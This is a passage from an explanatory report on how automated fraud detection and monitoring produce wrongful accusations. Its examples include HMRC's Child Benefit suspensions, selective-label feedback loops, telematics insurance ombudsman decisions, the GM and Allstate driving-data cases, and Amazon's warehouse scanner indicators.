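Wu calls this count-scale drift. When the threshold is a fixed number of accusations, the probability of fault needed to reach it falls with every source added. In the example, each added source divides the odds of fault at the threshold by eight. With six sources, the threshold would have to be four accusations to provide at least as much certainty as two out of three did. Better sources make the drift faster, because the lack of an accusation from a reliable source is stronger evidence of innocence. An insurer that buys more and better detectors without changing its threshold could therefore treat honest customers worse.

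Weighting the sources by hand doesn't solve the problem. Wu compares three kinds of source with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, which are typical of working systems. The first two count equally, although an accusation from the second should move the total 2.7 times as far as one from the first. Such a rule can accuse the less suspicious of two people and clear the more suspicious one, and no choice of threshold will fix that.

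His fix is to add up the weight of the evidence instead of counting accusations. The operator first estimates, from cases with known outcomes, how often each kind of source accuses people who are at fault and people who are not. Each accusation then adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, +1.50 in the example, and each silence adds −2.08. (Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the ratios.) The total, plus the logarithm of the starting odds, converts back into a probability, so a given threshold means the same thing however many sources there are. The ratios are calibrated if the estimated rates match the true rates.

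Sources that share an origin should get even less weight. When Dana's battery died, her insurer lost her speed, braking and location data at once, and a system that treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would count one dead battery three times. Wu gives such a group less weight the more strongly its members' errors are correlated, though he describes this discount as a rule of thumb.

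The mathematics applies to any system that adds up signals in this way, and Wu lists fraud triage as one example. There is little evidence that it matters in practice. His own system, which reads recorded business conversations and flags deals at risk, still adds up hand-set weights. He derived the repair but did not deploy it, and none of his experiments compares the two ways of combining evidence. He predicts that a vote-counting system's accusations will be less accurate in cases with many sources, but he has not yet tested this on his own records. The drift does no harm when every case has roughly the same number of sources.

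The result also depends on silence being informative, so each source must really have checked the person and found nothing. If Dana's insurer searches one towing firm's records and doesn't find her, the odds that someone towed her car should barely change.

### When a gap in the record counts against someone

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, treated missing records as a reason to suspend people's benefits. It pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK, but it had no reliable way to find those who had moved abroad. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline passenger data and name those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

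Airlines collect this data before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. A person who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. According to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*, some families in Northern Ireland flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across a border with no routine passport checks, so the government had no record of their return.

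In 2024, HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 people ineligible, about 1.1 per cent of the sample. The match wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of the other claimants, but they made up 46 per cent of the matches investigated, roughly what one would expect when so few claimants are ineligible. Experienced staff cleared 527 of them without contacting them, by checking payroll records for a job in the UK.

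For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC used temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it decided the check was too complicated for them to do first. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. Families take more trips over five years, so there were more chances for a return to go unrecorded. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened their cases. By April 2026 it had cleared 59 per cent of the claimants and found 38 per cent ineligible, with the rest undecided.

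HMRC treated a second kind of silence as evidence when it ended payments to people who did not answer its letter. For trips to most European countries, it sent claimants a 14-page form with 73 questions. Someone who has emigrated may well not reply, but someone who finds the form too hard may not reply either, so the 38 per cent could include eligible families. The figure could also be too low, because HMRC later let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably made the check easier to pass.

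HMRC said that its staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend the payments. But because the payroll check had been postponed, staff had little evidence besides the travel data.

How strongly a missing record counts against someone depends on how often innocent people leave the same gap. If a Belfast family flies home through Dublin, their return will be missing from the data even though they still live in Belfast, so the gap should hardly change the odds that they have moved away. When HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, it added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, put the payroll check back at the start and removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It also gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. Telematics insurers have the same problem when a device loses its satellite signal, since this can happen to innocent drivers too.

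### Learning from findings nobody rechecked

To know how often honest people trigger a detector, or to train scoring software, an organisation needs past cases whose correct answers, or labels, are known. Often it has labels only for cases that somebody chose to investigate, which is called the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias. If doctors do the definitive test only on patients they already suspect are ill, they can misjudge how accurate the first test was. The definitive test at least examines the patient again, whereas in fraud detection the label is often just the organisation's own earlier decision.

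*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) trained models to find claims that involve money laundering, using data from Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers. Fremtind settles 99.9 per cent of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. The dataset also had 148 laundering cases, all of which Fremtind had refused and reported to the authorities, 1,582 claims that its investigators had concluded were fraud, and 1,800 investigations that it had closed for lack of evidence. One version of the model used all three groups as examples of what to look for, so it was trained partly on claims from people against whom Fremtind could not make a case.

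The best model placed nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases among the 2 to 6 per cent of claims it ranked most suspicious. That is useful for choosing which claims a person should examine, which was the aim. But the result measures how well the model predicts the conclusions of Fremtind's investigators, which no court had confirmed. Goldar and colleagues also warn that the number of investigated claims may rise and fall with staffing and changes of focus, so a model can learn the fraud department's habits as well as the signs of fraud.

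Researchers have mostly studied the half of this problem that costs insurers money, which is fraud hidden among unexamined claims. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats a case without a fraud label as unknown instead of innocent, but it assumes that every confirmed fraud is real. *AMLgentex* (2025), on money laundering in banks, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Investigators who face many false alarms may mark some as suspicious just to be careful, and those errors then enter the training data.

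*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when each new fraud model learns from the flags of previous ones. The experiment used more than 500,000 real applications for bank accounts, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent. A bank that refuses an application never learns whether it was honest, but banks commonly use refusals as examples of fraud when they train the next model. The researchers set each new model's threshold so that it appeared to flag 5 per cent of honest applicants.

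At those rates, 99,000 of 100,000 applications would be honest. The model would wrongly flag 4,950 of them and catch at most 1,000 frauds, so more than four in five of its new "fraud" examples would be honest people. The next model then learns to flag people like them, and those flags count as correct because the bank's records list similar people as fraudsters. Over the experiment, the true error rate roughly tripled and reached 30 per cent among older applicants, while the measured rate stayed at 5 per cent.

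More capable models don't avoid this by themselves. In a simulated company in *Argo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of 308 delivery couriers were stealing orders. It labelled couriers as thieves if the company's risk software had earlier deactivated them or its staff had confirmed a theft. It then built several models and reached a score of 0.932, meaning they ranked a labelled thief above another courier about 93 per cent of the time. But the labels were reliable in only one direction, and the company's data contained better evidence. The instructions had recommended the flawed labels, so this is weak evidence about what GPT-6 Astra would choose on its own. In its closing note, it did write that the labels were not independent proof of intent.

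The UK's Department for Work and Pensions measures its fraud model in a similar way. The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and staff review those it flags. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counts a flag as correct if staff then refuse the payment. On that measure, the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct as its flags on the younger group.

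The department found this by comparing the model's flags with its staff's later decisions, and it said it would retrain the model. It also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests without telling them how the model scored each one, which limits the score's influence on their judgement. By this comparison, the model finds fraud 2.9 times as well as the random sample does. Both figures still depend on staff having been right to refuse.

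### Watching the flagged more closely

Organisations usually look harder at people they already suspect. Suppose that after Dana's first flag, her insurer checks her every week instead of every month. If she is honest and each check still has a 2 per cent error rate, her chance of another flag within a year is 65 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for an honest driver nobody has flagged. Much of the difference between the two drivers would come from the number of checks, even though a second flag would look like confirmation of the first.

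*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the example of a prediction system that sends police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the real crime rate. Its review of earlier research also found that feedback can reduce bias. Closer watching could help Dana if every clean week counted in her favour, as it would under Wu's repair, but it can only hurt her under a rule that counts flags alone.

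Feedback can also change who is left to watch. People from a group with low admission rates may stop applying, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). If honest claimants give up in the same way, dishonest ones make up a larger share of those who remain, and the detector's flags become more accurate even though the detector hasn't improved.

These loops cause errors even when every investigation reaches the right answer. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that learns about fraud only from the claims it investigates. Two features of a claim contributed equally to the risk of fraud, but the insurer initially gave the first twice as much weight. It always investigated the claim that looked most suspicious, which always had both features at their highest. After 1,000 investigations, it had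 learned a good deal about such claims, but its weights for the separate features were still wrong because it had never investigated a claim with only one of them. It would have continued to overestimate the risk of fraud for a claimant with only the first feature.

When the simulated insurer instead picked claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be picked, its estimates settled on the true values. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works. Testing it on real claims would require a set that an insurer had picked at random to investigate, and they note that such data are hard to get.

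### Why the owner may leave the errors in place

All of these errors can occur without a financial motive, and some of them cost the owner money. A model that learns to treat undetected fraud as honest will miss more of it, and an insurer that misjudges which features matter wastes its investigators' time. A large number of wrongful findings is therefore not evidence that the system's owner wanted them. The motive matters more when someone has to decide which errors are worth looking for.

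Suppose an insurer has refused 100 claims of $10,000 each, 20 of them valid. If each wrongful refusal costs it $750 on average, as in the earlier example, leaving the errors alone costs it $15,000. Finding and correcting them costs $200,000, plus the reviewers' wages. If the insurer instead rechecks 100 claims that it paid and finds 20 invalid ones, it learns how it lost $200,000 and how to avoid losing more. An insurer that cared only about costs would pay for the second review and skip the first, even if nobody there wanted honest claims refused. Without the first review, it might also sincerely believe that its error rate was low, as the bank in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues would have.

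Some owners do have a reason to care about wrongful flags. Banks usually limit them to about 5 per cent to avoid losing honest customers. But a limit helps only if the bank measures the rate correctly, which requires rechecking some of the people it turned away. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) is about how much fresh evidence from random audits an organisation needs before it lets software act alone. An owner who expects the audits to cost it money will have little interest in that question.

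HMRC's case fits neglect better than greed. It moved the payroll check because it was short of experienced staff. It gained nothing from its mistakes about the families it later cleared, because it repaid them, and it had to handle more than 22,500 calls. But the project's incentives favoured finding ineligible claims. HMRC expected to save £14 for every £1 it spent, compared with the government's usual minimum of £3. It tracked the losses it prevented and the number of ineligible claims it found, but had no direct measure of how claimants fared. It estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout. By April 2026 it had wrongly suspended payments to more than 14,000 people and paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

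HMRC began to correct the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, once phone calls had risen sharply and MPs and journalists had taken up the families' cases. Complaints about Child Benefit, one of the indicators HMRC was watching, had not increased. The calls stood out partly because HMRC had opened most of the 23,794 cases within about six weeks. If the same errors had been spread over several years, any rise in calls might have gone unnoticed.

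## Telematics insurance: from driving data to a cancelled policy

HMRC learned of its mistakes because thousands of families called within a few weeks. A driver who loses her car insurance over a faulty reading usually complains alone, to the company that holds the data. In the UK she can then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public body that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. Its published decisions are among the most detailed accounts of how driving data leads to a cancelled policy, and one of them closely resembles Dana's case.

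### From the car to the score

A telematics system works in steps, and an error at one step carries into the next. First, a box on the windscreen, a phone app or the car's own computer uses satellite signals to locate the car and an accelerometer to measure how sharply it speeds up, slows down or turns. A receiver normally needs signals from at least four satellites to fix its position, and it can lose them in a tunnel, under a garage roof or when its aerial fails.

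The software then has to decide who was driving. A box fitted to a car records whoever drives it, including a brother who borrows it for the weekend. A phone travels with its owner, so it may record a journey she took by bus.

Next, the software matches each position to a road and looks up the speed limit. Suppose Dana is driving at 48 mph on a 50 mph road that runs beside a 20 mph street. A position error of a few metres can make the software place her on the street and record her as 28 mph over the limit. If the map's speed limit for a road is out of date, the software checks every driver on that road against the wrong limit.

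The software also picks out events such as speeding and hard braking. At 60 mph a car covers about 27 metres a second. If one recorded position is 29 metres too far ahead, a program that calculates speed from the distance between positions will get 125 mph for that second. A well-designed system discards the reading, because no ordinary car gains 65 mph in a second.

Finally, the system combines all this into a score. Some insurers score drivers cumulatively, which makes a bad start hard to make up. If Dana scores 50 for ten weeks and then 90 for two, her average is still only 57. An error in one part of the score can also hold the total down. If acceleration makes up a fifth of the score and is stuck at zero, she can never get above 80.

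The insurer may use the score to change her price or cancel her policy, and can use the underlying data as evidence when she makes a claim. By then, its staff may be looking at a number derived from the original reading in several steps.

### A passenger's phone

Thirty-nine people are suing the US insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity over the alleged collection of driving data through phone apps. *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, summarises their complaint. They allege that Arity's tracking code was in Allstate's own app and in others that the companies paid to include it, such as one that helps people find cheap petrol. The code allegedly recorded where people went, how fast they moved, how hard they braked and whether they were handling their phones. The suit is partly about who was driving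 when the data was recorded. The complaint also alleges that Allstate used the data to set prices and refuse cover, and that the companies sold it to other insurers.

The plaintiffs say the code could not reliably detect whether the phone's owner was driving. It allegedly counted trips by bus, by taxi and in friends' cars, and even roller coaster rides, as the owner's driving.

On March 3, 2026, Judge Jeremy Daniel let much of the case go ahead. At this stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law, so he made no finding that any of this had happened. On that assumption, he held that a report on someone's driving is misleading under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports, if it omits the fact that she was not driving. The claim under that Act is against Arity, which the plaintiffs describe as a consumer reporting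 agency.

Daniel dismissed some other claims, including two under computer-hacking laws, and limited what drivers can recover. Under the filed rate doctrine, courts treat an insurance price as reasonable if a regulator has approved it. Even a driver who proves that a bus ride raised her premium therefore can't recover the increase through many of her state-law claims, though she can still seek the fixed sums that some statutes provide.

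In a separate suit, Texas alleges that Allstate and Arity collected data on more than 45 million people. Allstate says that Arity helps people get an accurate price after they consent, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*. A judge dismissed the suit because neither company had enough of a presence in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reported that appeal judges seemed split over whether Texas could sue Arity in the state.

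Insurers that track people openly can let them correct such mistakes. Most insurers in the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) said policyholders could check their trips in an app and report any they had taken as a passenger, often within a short time limit. This leaves customers to find the insurer's mistakes. If the allegations against Allstate are true, many people could not have done so because they did not know anyone was recording their trips.

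### Zero satellites

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5753505* concerns a driver, Mr S, who took out a telematics policy with Haven Insurance in January 2024. He fitted the device to his windscreen himself. Another company, which the decision calls firm T, supplied the device and monitored its output. Firm T expected it to connect to between five and 12 satellites on each journey, and it did so for more than seven months, until the number dropped to zero in late August.

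Firm T told Haven that it suspected a jammer, a device that blocks satellite signals. Haven did not ask Mr S about this. On 17 October, about seven weeks after the signal disappeared, Haven told him his cover would end at midnight.

When Mr S called, an adviser said Haven thought he had taken the device off the windscreen, and added that his car had not moved for three weekends in a row. Mr S replied that he had been away for two of them and ill for the third. His father called later and heard a different accusation, this time that Mr S had used a jammer. Haven also told Mr S that it would put his details on an insurance fraud register.

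Mr S complained, but Haven stood by its decision. Firm T, which had raised the flag, had also reviewed the data and was still confident. The ombudsman service's investigator then sided with Haven too. He thought the policy let Haven cancel without notice if it merely suspected a blocker, but said the service could look again if Mr S had the device checked and it turned out to be faulty.

The ombudsman, Susan Ewins, disagreed. The policy terms she quoted allowed Haven to cancel if it "finds" unauthorised interference, but promised a new device if a fault had some other cause. Haven therefore had to establish the cause by talking to Mr S or arranging an inspection. The device might have been faulty, or something else in the car might have blocked the signal without his knowledge. Haven said it had not contacted him because service calls did not apply to devices installed by customers. Ewins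 thought this was unfair and inconsistent with the policy.

She also noted that Haven knew his driving score was 92 per cent, so he had no obvious reason to hide his driving. He had contacted Haven more than once when he thought the device had recorded the wrong speed limit, and Haven had previously asked him about two weeks when the car did not move, so it could easily have asked him about the satellites.

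Ewins ordered Haven to refund the cost of the policyholder's replacement insurance up to 14 January 2025, when the original policy would have ended. Haven also had to refund what he had spent on transport before he bought the new policy, add 8 per cent interest to both sums, and pay him £350 for distress and inconvenience.

She did not rule out a jammer, and the decision contains no figure for how often innocent faults produce a reading of zero. Haven was wrong to treat a flag as a finding of fault.

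Haven had little financial reason to check before cancelling. Because Mr S had made a claim on the policy, he owed the full year's premium even after the cancellation. Until he complained, Haven's mistake meant it could collect that premium without insuring him for the last three months. Nothing in the decision suggests that this was why Haven cancelled.

### Bad readings and bad guesses

In another case, an insurer gave a driver called Maria seven days' notice of cancellation because its system had recorded her doing 125 mph on a motorway. The Financial Ombudsman Service checked with the car's manufacturer and learned that her small, unmodified hatchback had a top speed of 112 mph. The system had also recorded the speed during rush hour. The insurer had to remove the cancellation from her record, cover the extra cost of her new policy and pay her £200.

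Maria was lucky that the error was so large. If the system had recorded 105 mph, she could not have used the car's top speed to disprove it, and her only evidence would have been her word and the traffic conditions. Checks for impossible readings miss plausible errors, which are also the hardest for a driver to disprove.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4455897* is about a faulty driving score. Dr A's acceleration score was stuck at zero from 17 January 2023, soon after his policy began. His overall score fell, and IGO4, the firm that ran the policy, charged him more. He disputed the data, but IGO4 cancelled the policy while it was still investigating, because he had not paid the increase. It refused to reinstate him when he then offered to pay.

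IGO4 said its data provider had found no anomalies. It argued that a broken accelerometer would also have produced a zero for braking, and the braking score was above zero. This makes one kind of fault less likely, but it doesn't explain why Dr A's acceleration score never changed in six months of driving. IGO4 also objected that the ombudsman service had no specialists in the field. The ombudsman replied that the service didn't need them to see that IGO4 had not answered the question. She upheld the complaint and awarded Dr A £200, on top of any extra he had paid for new insurance.

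The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5566796* concerned a dispute over how to interpret accurate driving data. Aioi Nissay Dowa, trading as Tesco Bank Box Insurance, suspected that a young driver, Mr O, was delivering food, which his policy did not cover. He kept stopping at fast-food outlets, didn't take the shortest routes, made U-turns and repeatedly drove through the same towns. After the insurer told him it would cancel his policy, he cancelled it himself to keep an insurer's cancellation off his record. The insurer charged him an £80 fee.

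Mr O said that he was the first of his friends to get a car. He drove to work four days a week and to college on another, picked up his girlfriend, and met friends to eat in parks and at a friend's memorial. The ombudsman service's investigator went through the disputed days. He counted four trips on 13 November 2023 that could have been deliveries, but only if one assumed that Mr O was a delivery driver. He found only one on 15 November, a visit to a drive-through followed by a trip to the girlfriend's house. Several of the other supposed deliveries ended in car parks, where a courier would have little reason to go.

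The ombudsman agreed that the insurer had good reason to be suspicious. But the insurer had to show that Mr O was probably making deliveries, and given his explanations, the data alone was not enough. She awarded him £400 and a refund of the fee. He still had to pay £1,227.21 for the cover he had used, including extra miles.

### When the insurer wins

The Financial Ombudsman Service also accepts telematics data that drivers dispute. In *DRN-5602010*, a device recorded a customer of Accredited Insurance driving at 46 mph in a 20 mph zone and, shortly afterwards, at 35 mph in a 20 mph zone. The firm that arranged the policy conceded that the satellite data for the second event was questionable. The driver argued that one bad reading showed the device was faulty.

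The ombudsman accepted the firm's explanation of why the first reading was probably right and the second probably wrong, but his decision doesn't include that explanation. He also relied on the firm's own description of its checks as thorough. A receiver can give a bad reading on one street and a good one on the next. But the driver had no outside fact, like Maria's top speed, that could be used to test the data, so the case depended on whether the ombudsman believed the firm.

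In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5931993*, Admiral's device rated Mr B's driving as poor, though his previous insurer's device had not. His score didn't improve when he changed how he drove, so he cancelled before Admiral could and paid a £160 fee. He complained that Admiral had penalised him for journeys that began before its night-driving period (10 pm to 4 am) and ended during it.

Admiral explained that its scores are cumulative, so they improve slowly. The ombudsman found no fault in the data and noted that Mr B had not reported one while he was insured. He held that Admiral could use its "commercial discretion" in deciding how to score Mr B, and he did not think the method unreasonable. But he did not ask whether it predicted accidents better than the previous insurer's method, so Mr B never learned which insurer had judged him correctly.

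### What the ombudsman sees and the driver doesn't

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance* describes how it handles such complaints. The service asks how the insurer checked the device, the location and the speed limit, and how it calculates the score, including the weight of each driving behaviour. It examines scores for single trips and over time, which can reveal a score that never changes. It will usually accept a cancellation for low scores if the policy allows one, it sees no problem with the data and the driver had a reasonable chance to improve.

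The service doesn't share the weights with the customer, because they may be commercially sensitive. This lets an independent person see the formula while keeping it from the insurer's competitors. But a driver who doesn't know whether night driving counts for 5 per cent of her score or 40 per cent can't tell which readings are worth disputing. Mr B saw his data, but it did not necessarily show where he had lost points.

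The service normally holds the insurer responsible for the device and its data, even when another company manages them. An insurer that hires another company to monitor drivers, as Haven hired firm T, can therefore still face a complaint about the monitoring. In *Roggenkamp*, by contrast, the US court found no conflict of interest because the work was split between two companies.

Four of these six drivers won, but their complaints can't show how often telematics cancellations are wrong. The six weren't chosen at random, and drivers who accept a cancellation, whether because they were at fault or because they gave up, never reach the ombudsman. A reversal also doesn't always prove that the original finding was wrong, since Mr S may have had a jammer. As with the WISeR refusals, measuring the error rate would require rechecking a random sample.

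Counting cancellations would also be an unreliable way to count an insurer's accusations. Mr O, Mr B and Accredited's customer all cancelled their own policies to avoid having an insurer do it, and Haven recorded its cancellation of Mr S's policy as his own request. This spares drivers higher premiums from other insurers.

In the successful cases, drivers received £200 to £400 for distress. If one in twenty drivers whose policies were wrongly cancelled complained and won £350, the insurer would pay an average of £17.50 per wrongful cancellation, plus a twentieth of whatever refunds it owed. An insurer that cared only about money might therefore not bother to telephone drivers before cancelling.

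### Price changes in Maryland

Cancellation is the harshest result, but most drivers with telematics are more likely to see their price change. The Maryland Insurance Administration surveyed 18 insurers with about four-fifths of the state's car insurance market. Among the 16 that had a telematics programme, the share of policies enrolled rose from 9.5 per cent in 2021 to 13.2 per cent (303,845 policies) in 2023.

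Some programmes did not change prices at renewal. Among the 263,703 policies in programmes that could, telematics scores in 2023 raised the price for 23.6 per cent, lowered it for 31.2 per cent and made no difference for 45.2 per cent.

The figures don't quite support the regulator's conclusion that a policyholder had only about a 31 per cent chance of a lower premium from joining. The group whose premiums didn't change includes people who joined too late in 2023 to renew that year. It may also include drivers who had already received a discount, because many insurers set the score once and change it only if the customer asks for more monitoring. The survey also left out people who cancelled or quit the programme during the year, some of whom may have left because their premiums rose.

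Telematics doesn't only raise prices, since prices fell on more policies than they rose. The survey counted price changes but didn't test the scores behind them, so it can't show whether the right drivers paid more. All 16 insurers said their process was fully automated. Many said they regularly audited their data, and nine had written rules for governing their algorithms.

Drivers in Maryland also have protections that Mr S lacked. With a few exceptions, state law forbids insurers to make telematics a condition of cover. Many of the insurers said they used the data only to set prices, not to decide whom to insure, so a bad reading would make a driver's policy more expensive but would not end it.

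### General Motors and the brokers

A driver may not have agreed to telematics. From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of people in Smart Driver, a feature it presented as a way to drive more safely. On October 29, 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle allegations that it had sold enrollees' driving and location data to brokers, who resold it to insurers. Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*, reports that a coalition of 36 attorneys general brought the case.

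The claims concern nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The $220 million settlement, which GM pays to the states, comes to about $21 per driver. GM must now get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares their driving data. It also agreed to oversee and train its dealers, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*.

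Oregon's attorney general said his investigation found that some drivers paid higher premiums as a result. This is one side's conclusion, and the case settled before any court tested it. GM said the settlement reinforced privacy steps it had already taken, according to *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims* (Stempel, 2026).

Two other government cases ended in settlements. In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, subject to a court's approval, the California Attorney General's Office announced. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, finalized an order that bars GM from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years GM must also let people request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it.

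Drivers are pursuing a class action against GM and two of the brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. In April 2026 a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed (*In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection*, 2026). As in the Allstate case, the judge assumed the complaint's account was true without deciding whether it was.

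According to that account, the brokers turned GM's data into driving scores and sold insurers access to them. Verisk paid GM a share of its revenue. LexisNexis guaranteed GM a minimum annual payment if GM supplied data from a certain percentage of the cars it sold that year. GM rewarded dealers who activated its OnStar service for buyers and penalised those who didn't. These payments depended on how many cars and insurers took part, so they gave GM and its dealers a reason to enrol more drivers but not to check whether the scores were accurate.

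According to the complaint, GM also relaunched its own insurance business in 2020 and used OnStar data to quote prices. If so, the same company made the car, recorded the driving and set the premium.

### Telematics in a disputed claim

An insurer has most to gain from its own data when a driver makes a claim, since one refusal can save far more than a price rise brings in. Yet there are few documented cases of insurers using their own telematics data to refuse a claim. None of the six ombudsman decisions is about a refused claim, and the lawsuits against Allstate and GM concern prices, cover and privacy. Insurers may rarely do it. They may also use the data as one item among many and leave it out of the refusal letter, or settle most disputes before anyone publishes a decision.

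Telematics can also expose false claims. Suppose another motorist says that Dana rear-ended him at ten past five, but her device recorded her car parked a mile away at the time. Her insurer would have to pay him if his claim succeeded, so it has a strong incentive to find and use the recording. Well-documented examples of this are also scarce, so it is hard to say how often it happens.

Only Dana has a reason to look for a recording that would help her against her insurer. She may not find one, because many companies in the Maryland survey said that data disappears from the device or app once it reaches the insurer. Deleting it protects drivers' privacy if someone steals a phone, but it can leave the insurer with the only full record.

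Mr O's case is the clearest of the six in which the data helped to clear a driver. The insurer had used maps of his journeys to argue that he was delivering food. The investigator compared the same journeys with Mr O's explanations and found that the stops in car parks, which had looked suspicious, supported his account.

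## Workplace monitoring: from tracking to dismissal

Mr O's insurer suspected him because his journeys looked like a delivery driver's. Companies that delivery drivers work for collect the same kind of record and can use it to cut off the drivers' income. Many drivers work for platform companies, which offer jobs through an app, usually treat workers as self-employed, and end the relationship by deactivating the worker's account.

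Companies now monitor workers by scanning their faces, badge swipes, emails, keystrokes and rest times, among other things, according to *The Gig Trap* (2025), a Human Rights Watch report on platform work in the United States.

### From a detour to a deactivated account

Suppose Dana drives for a ride-hailing company whose fares rise with distance. A bridge closes, so she takes five passengers the long way round that week. The app records her position, and the company's software compares each trip with the shortest route on the map. One of its rules counts five overlong trips in a week as a sign that a driver is inflating fares, so the software flags and blocks her account. An employee on the fraud team looks at the five maps and agrees. The company then messages Dana to say it has ended her contract for fraud.

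In a warehouse, the same steps usually take longer. Gaps between scans go into a productivity score, a low score brings a warning, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. A camera facing a van driver could work the same way. Its software could count a glance at the wing mirror as distraction and lower her safety score.

The company has a different interest at each step. It already needs Dana's location to match her with passengers and price her trips, so checking the data for fraud costs little extra. In a warehouse, tracking helps raise output, because a manager who knows everyone's pace can move people where they are needed and press slow workers to speed up. Flags protect the company from fraud losses, since passengers who pay for a detour may demand a refund or switch to a rival. Blocking an account stops further losses immediately, but the driver loses income while she waits. When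 someone eventually checks the flag, the company has an interest in keeping the check short, because it pays the checker's wages.

These interests are less direct than an insurer's. An insurer that refuses a valid $10,000 claim keeps $10,000, whereas a ride-hailing company that removes an honest driver loses its share of her future fares. The company would rather keep her, but finding out which drivers are honest may cost it more than losing some of them.

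Suppose one flag in three is correct, as with the tampering detector, and a proper review takes an hour, costs $40 and always reaches the right answer. If the company removes every flagged driver without a review, it wrongly removes two out of three on average, so reviewing saves money only if each wrongful removal costs the company more than $60. When other drivers are waiting nearby to take Dana's trips, the cost may well be lower than that. When drivers are scarce and replacing one costs $300, reviewing saves the company an average of $160 per flag. This calculation leaves out Dana's own loss, which could be weeks of income.

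### Amazon's scanners

In Amazon's large French warehouses, each worker carries a scanner that logs the items they store, pick and pack. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the subsidiary that runs the warehouses €32 million. The CNIL objected to three indicators that Amazon calculated from the scans (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). The first, the "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. The second recorded when a scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more, and the third recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. Amazon kept the data and the indicators for 31 days, and used scanner data to plan work, train people and assess each worker every week.

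The CNIL thought that workers might have to justify any pause, however short. An idle scanner is weak evidence in the same way as HMRC's missing return flights. It shows only that nobody scanned anything for a while, and the worker could have been resting, helping a colleague or looking for a missing box.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business and its high performance targets could justify using scanners, but it thought weekly totals would be enough to assess and train workers. When it set the fine, it took into account that the pressure on workers "contributed directly to the company's economic gains" and gave Amazon an advantage over other online retailers.

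IAPP's *Amazon appeals CNIL fine related to employee monitoring* (2024) reported that Amazon appealed the fine and denied that the system was unnecessarily intrusive. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon had told the CNIL that it needed the scan-speed indicator to manage its stock and orders.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on December 23, 2025 that all three indicators were lawful, and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The court found that the scan-speed indicator was meant to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. It also found that the idle-time indicator ignored short pauses and did not govern legally required breaks. The CNIL had described the third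 indicator as covering any interruption of one to ten minutes, but the court found that it applied only just before and after scheduled breaks.

Amazon lost on data storage because the court agreed with the CNIL that the company had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days. The court called this serious negligence. Amazon did not contest some other breaches, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly.

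Storing data for less time protects workers' privacy, but it can make an accusation harder to answer. A worker told she was idle on Tuesday at 3:10 may remember that a conveyor had jammed. If the only remaining record is a weekly total of 47 idle minutes, she has no specific incident to explain. The case was about what Amazon could record and keep, and did not settle how much a manager may rely on an indicator when deciding whether to dismiss someone.

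### Two reviewers in Kraków

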